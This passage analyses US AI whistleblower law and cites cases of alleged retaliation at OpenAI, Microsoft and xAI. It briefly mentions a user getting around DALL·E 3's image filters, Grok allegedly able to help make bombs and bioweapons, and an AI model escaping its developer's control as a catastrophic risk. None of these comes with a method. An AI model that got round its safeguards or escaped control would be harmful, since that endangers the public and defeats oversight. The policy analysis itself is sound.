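The exit agreements are strong evidence against Achiam's view, since they forbade even criticism that revealed no secrets. Another signer, former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton, credited the company with changing them, but said in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages". The hiring record so far is mildly reassuring. According to AIWI, two signers, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler,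 later went to work for Anthropic.

Mowshowitz thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial but that the fourth was "asking a lot". He suggested that some rules are worth keeping even though a person should break them in an extreme case and accept the consequences. Under that approach, employees would have a duty to warn the public in such a case but no promise of protection. Only people who could afford to lose their jobs would be able to give warnings, and four OpenAI employees had not felt able to put their names even to a letter that revealed nothing.

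### Retaliation disputes since the letter

In several later disputes, people say they were punished for what they said inside the company. The earliest began before the letter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems, says he received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. He says that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than just warned again. OpenAI's main stated reason was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers, but he says he had removed the confidential parts. Mowshowitz, who summarised this account from a podcast interview, noted that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

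In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for how people may use its products. She had told colleagues that she opposed plans to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, a subject close to Jones's. According to The Currency, OpenAI told her she was dismissed for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Futurism reports that OpenAI denied any link between her departure and the concerns she had raised. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute, and no lawsuit is publicly known.

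Devin Kim, an engineer who joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership post, sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in California on 9 June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says he complained repeatedly that neglecting safety in the chatbot Grok would lead the company to break the law. He says his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards he wanted, although Musk expected proper safety testing. Ba then fired Kim in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present on safety to the company's leaders.

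The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. On 16 October 2026, Kim told a New York City Council hearing that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. Kang (2026) reports in *xAI Safety* that a senior SpaceX manager was asked about the dismissal at the hearing and said she did not know about it. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed the manager was lying. Kang mentions no ruling in the case.

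Kim has interests of his own. He is seeking damages, he sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market flotation, and he had just become president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks he describes. None of this makes his account false, and the timing of his dismissal is suspicious if he has described it correctly. But so far the public has heard almost nothing from the other side.

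In all three accounts, the employees' trouble began after they reported concerns internally. If even one of them is accurate, asking workers to report internally first does not keep them safe, and the signers had good reason to insist on anonymity. The cases can't show how common retaliation is, since people whose managers listened to them have no reason to sue or call a newspaper. The better outcomes don't show this either. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, but he had not criticised anyone there. Jones's case is more informative, because he publicly accused his employer by name and kept his job. But by then his allegations were in the national press, and dismissing him would have brought Microsoft more bad coverage.

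## Whether the law would protect someone in Jones's position

Microsoft did not dismiss Jones, so no court has had to decide whether the law protected him. If it had dismissed him, his case would have depended on which workers the law covers, what they may report, how serious the problem must be, and who may receive the report. Jones was an ordinary employee, and most whistleblower laws cover ordinary employees. His difficulties would have come from what he reported and from some of the places he sent it.

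### The law when Jones made his reports

Washington State law most likely governed Jones's job, since Microsoft has its headquarters there and he wrote to the state's attorney general. The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the research group LawAI, describes separate federal statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, alongside state statutes and rules made by judges. No federal statute in force was written for AI workers.

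The nearest federal law is the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that AI workers may be able to use it if a publicly traded company breaks securities law in marketing its technology. Microsoft is publicly traded, but Jones accused it of keeping risks from consumers, not from investors.

That leaves the judge-made rule that an employer may not fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress from whistleblower groups, counts 47 states that offer this kind of protection. According to LawAI, whistleblowing often qualifies when it improves public safety or helps law enforcement. This was probably Jones's best protection, but it was weak. Even lawyers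 often can't predict how a court will apply the rule, and in its narrowest form it forbids only dismissal, so it might not have protected him from a demotion or a threat.

California Labor Code section 1102.5 is clearer. It forbids retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any federal, state or local law. It covers reports to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. An engineer employed in California could have relied on it for many of the reports Jones made, but only after identifying a law that Microsoft might have broken.

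### Dangers that break no law

LawAI considers that condition the most important gap in the California statute. It gives the example of an employee whose safety tests show that a model gives extremely effective help with making a biological weapon once a user gets around its safeguards. If the company releases the model anyway, it may have broken no law, and section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who told the government. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that this will happen often with new technology. They cite the file-sharing service Napster, which launched in 1999, years before courts settled whether such services were legal.

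Some laws protect warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. Illinois and New York use this standard for private employees, and the federal government uses it for its own staff. Jones's complaint would need this broader protection, since no statute obviously forbids an image generator to put lingerie in a picture of a car crash. But the images he reported were much less dangerous than a biological weapon, so he might have failed this test as well.

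### Jones's reports under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, and it is not limited to companies that develop AI models, so Jones would qualify. The table shows whether each of his reports went to a recipient listed in the bill, leaving aside for now whether the content would qualify.

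| Recipient | On the bill's list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| His managers | Yes | They had supervisory authority over him |
| Microsoft's incident system and Office of Responsible AI | Probably | He needed a reasonable belief that the staff there could investigate or act |
| Microsoft's internal forum | Doubtful | Most readers had no authority to act |
| OpenAI | No | It was neither his employer nor a public authority |
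| The public, through LinkedIn | No | The list includes no public route |
| Members of Congress and Senate committee staff | Yes | The list includes any member or committee of Congress |
| Washington's attorney general | Probably | The office is a law enforcement agency, but the list does not mention states |
| The FTC | Yes | It is a regulatory agency |
| Microsoft's board | Probably | Directors can order an investigation, though outside directors may not count as "working for" the company |

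The bill may not protect a disclosure to Washington's attorney general. It lists "the Attorney General", which in a federal statute normally means the US one, but it also lists "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without the word "federal", which could include a state office. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to add state attorneys general explicitly, so they evidently aren't sure the current wording covers them.

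Microsoft's security staff told Jones to report to OpenAI, yet the bill would not clearly stop an employer from punishing a worker who followed such an instruction.

The FTC letter is a mixed case because Jones also posted it on LinkedIn. If Microsoft had dismissed him that week, it could have said that it objected only to the post. As Gitau and colleagues explain the bill's burden of proof, Jones would have had to show that his report to the agency was a contributing factor in the dismissal, but not that it was the only reason.

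### A violation or a substantial danger

Besides going to a listed recipient, the report must concern an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation", or something the worker reasonably believes to be one. Jones called his bypass a vulnerability, but the bill uses the term for a security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology "by theft or other means". A user who gets around DALL·E 3's filters can generate forbidden images but does not obtain the model.

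Jones would therefore need an AI violation, which the bill defines in two ways. One is any violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI. His best argument would be that Microsoft violated the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces. Microsoft was marketing Copilot Designer to all ages even though, by his account, it knew what harmless prompts could produce. He would have to prove only that he reasonably believed this was illegal, not that it was. Microsoft could reply that he asked the FTC to help educate the public, which suggests he didn't think the company had broken the law. The argument would also offer little protection for his December reports, which were mainly about the bypass.

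The other kind of AI violation is a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Jones was specific. He named the product and the prompts and kept the pictures. Whether the danger was substantial is much less clear. A court might well find the car-crash pictures offensive but not dangerous. A bypass that let people mass-produce sexual images of real women would be a stronger case, and the companies' denials would not defeat it if Jones's belief was reasonable. He had tested the technique himself, and for weeks nobody told him that it didn't work.

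Jones would have more trouble with the words "failure to appropriately respond," which, Gitau and colleagues write, appear in no other federal whistleblower law. A worker might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could point to any response, however cosmetic. Microsoft could have cited its meetings with Jones and the feedback it passed to OpenAI.

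Jones's protection could also depend on when he reported. When he first told his managers about the bypass, Microsoft had not yet had a chance to respond. On a strict reading, he was reporting a danger but not yet a failure to respond to it, so that part of the definition would not have protected him. A court might avoid that perverse result, since the bill expressly protects reports to supervisors. But as drafted, the bill's protection is least certain for early internal reports, the kind Microsoft says it wants.

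### The exclusion for common commercial products

The bill's definition of an "artificial system" excludes any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", and gives a word processor and a map navigation system as examples. Microsoft could argue that Copilot Designer, a consumer app, was such a product.

The argument would probably fail. A word processor with AI features still works without them, whereas Copilot Designer did nothing except generate images with AI. The exclusion is also part of the definition of "artificial system", a term that one of the bill's alternative definitions of artificial intelligence does not use. That definition covers "a set of techniques, including machine learning", designed to approximate a cognitive task, which describes DALL·E 3 reasonably well. The exclusion would be a bigger problem if Microsoft had put the same generator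 inside Word, because an employee who reported identical pictures could then face a dispute over whether the generator counted as part of the word processor.

### What a successful claim would bring

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not issued a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the worker into arbitration first. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward for information.

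As far as is known, Jones lost no pay, so the bill's double back pay would have given him nothing. The bill also forbids threats and harassment, but only in response to a protected report. Microsoft's legal department demanded that Jones delete a letter he had posted on LinkedIn. The bill doesn't protect such a post, so Microsoft could make the same demand if the bill were law.

### California's SB 53 and New York's law

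California partly closed its own gap in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. Jones worked for neither company and probably didn't have a California contract.

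The provisions of SB 53 that LawAI cites give employees two levels of protection. Any employee may report a violation of law, including a breach of SB 53 itself, because section 1102.5 already protects such reports. Only "covered employees", who are staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", may report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. The risk has to be foreseeable but need not have caused any harm yet. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported that the final text covers only employees in critical safety roles, and mostly after harm has occurred. Its account wrongly applies the limit on roles to the whole law, when that limit covers only reports of catastrophic risk where no law has been broken.

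Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, read the law the same way as LawAI, but Koch also co-wrote LawAI's analysis, so this is not independent confirmation. Nobody yet knows how large the covered group is. LawAI thinks it could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Testing was not part of Jones's job, so he would probably not be covered even under the broader reading.

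The subject of Jones's complaint would rule him out anyway. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Violent and sexualised pictures fall far short of this definition. An OpenAI employee in California with Jones's complaint would do better to use the older section 1102.5 and argue that the company had misled consumers.

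SB 53 includes something Jones had asked Microsoft for. It requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief the board every quarter. The penalty for retaliation is small, at no more than $10,000 per violation, although a worker can also sue for damages.

New York would have treated Jones better. Its general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. The standard also doesn't require the employer to have failed to respond, so Microsoft's meetings with Jones would have mattered less. He would still have had to persuade a court that the pictures endangered someone's health or safety. His LinkedIn posts would almost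 certainly still have been unprotected. Gitau and colleagues write that direct disclosure to the public has no precedent in American whistleblower law.

### How broad protection should be

Sunny Gandhi, a vice president of Encode AI, defended the narrowing of SB 53, which his advocacy group co-sponsored. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if a law protects too many people, the number who might use it unfairly against companies "goes really high". He said his group also took seriously AI companies' concern for their trade secrets. Neither point supports a threshold of 50 casualties. Limiting who receives a report can protect trade secrets without requiring an employee to foresee a minimum number of casualties.

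Bullock and Arnold take roughly that position. They support the Senate bill and want it to cover dangers that aren't illegal, but they defend its short list of recipients. They argue that without limits, a disgruntled employee could take important technical secrets to a competitor. They accept that disclosures to the media and to watchdog groups will "for better or worse" go unprotected. LawAI adds that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. Federal trade secret law already has a similar limit, giving immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

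An employee can avoid both risks by leaving the secret details out of a public warning, as Jones did in his LinkedIn letter, but the Senate bill would not protect such a warning.

The most detailed proposals for wider protection come from advocates. Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, want Congress to pass a stronger version of the bill. They would protect a public disclosure if earlier reports had brought no adequate action within a reasonable period, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if official channels were futile. Under that rule, Jones's LinkedIn letter in December would probably still not be protected, because he posted it only 13 days after first telling his managers. The FTC letter he posted in March, after three months of complaints, would have a much better chance of protection.

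Another proposed amendment would cover outside evaluators who have access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. Jones was an outside tester of OpenAI's products, and the company could have closed his account without breaking the bill's rules. The amendment would not have helped him, because the products he was using were public.

The bill also does not mention equity, and courts have not settled whether "back pay" includes unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues would add it explicitly, citing self-reported figures in which shares make up 44% to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic. This change would matter more to someone in Daniel Kokotajlo's position than to Jones.

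The strongest proposal in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) is to ban companies from imposing non-disclosure agreements that would bar protected reports. Under the Senate bill, a company could not enforce such an agreement against a worker who had made a protected report, but it could still ask everyone to sign one. The paper cites a report by the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit agency, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The SEC already treats merely imposing such an agreement as a violation, and one case led to an $18 million penalty. Trade secrets are not a reason to oppose the change, because it would protect only reports that the bill already allows.

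Luskin, a researcher at Princeton who previously worked in whistleblower law, also proposes letting workers report that a company has broken its own safety rules. This could have helped Jones if he had been able to identify a Microsoft rule that Copilot Designer broke. But companies might respond by writing vaguer rules.

### The position in December 2026

None of the federal proposals is known to have become law. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Sen. Chuck Grassley introduced it, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, still showed that referral as the last action a year later. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, lists 22 groups behind a letter to the committee's chairman, and the House has a companion bill with sponsors from both parties.

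In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons tried a faster route, proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had cleared only its committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). No record of a vote on the whistleblower amendment has been found.

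The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the same month, offers similar remedies but covers less. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes protection for workers who report "a violation of federal AI law" and doesn't mention dangers that are legal. Jones would have struggled to name such a violation. Trahan's office says the draft would raise leading state whistleblower laws to a national standard, but it covers less than New York's law or SB 53 in this respect. In July the two sponsors and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements, but not whistleblower protection.

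The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects the greatest effect on laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety measures. The draft exempts laws of general applicability, so section 1102.5 and New York's general whistleblower law should survive. But a right to report violations is less useful when there are fewer rules to violate. The whistleblower groups made that argument to Congress in December 2025, in a letter that Kokotajlo and Lawrence Lessig also signed. Later that month, President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws.

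In September 2026, by contrast, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished. FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that the appeal was open to any worker with inside knowledge and named no company. When the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, James will be able to take companies that breach it to court. An engineer in Washington State could use the portal too, but if the employer retaliated, the engineer would probably have to rely on Washington's law rather than New York's.
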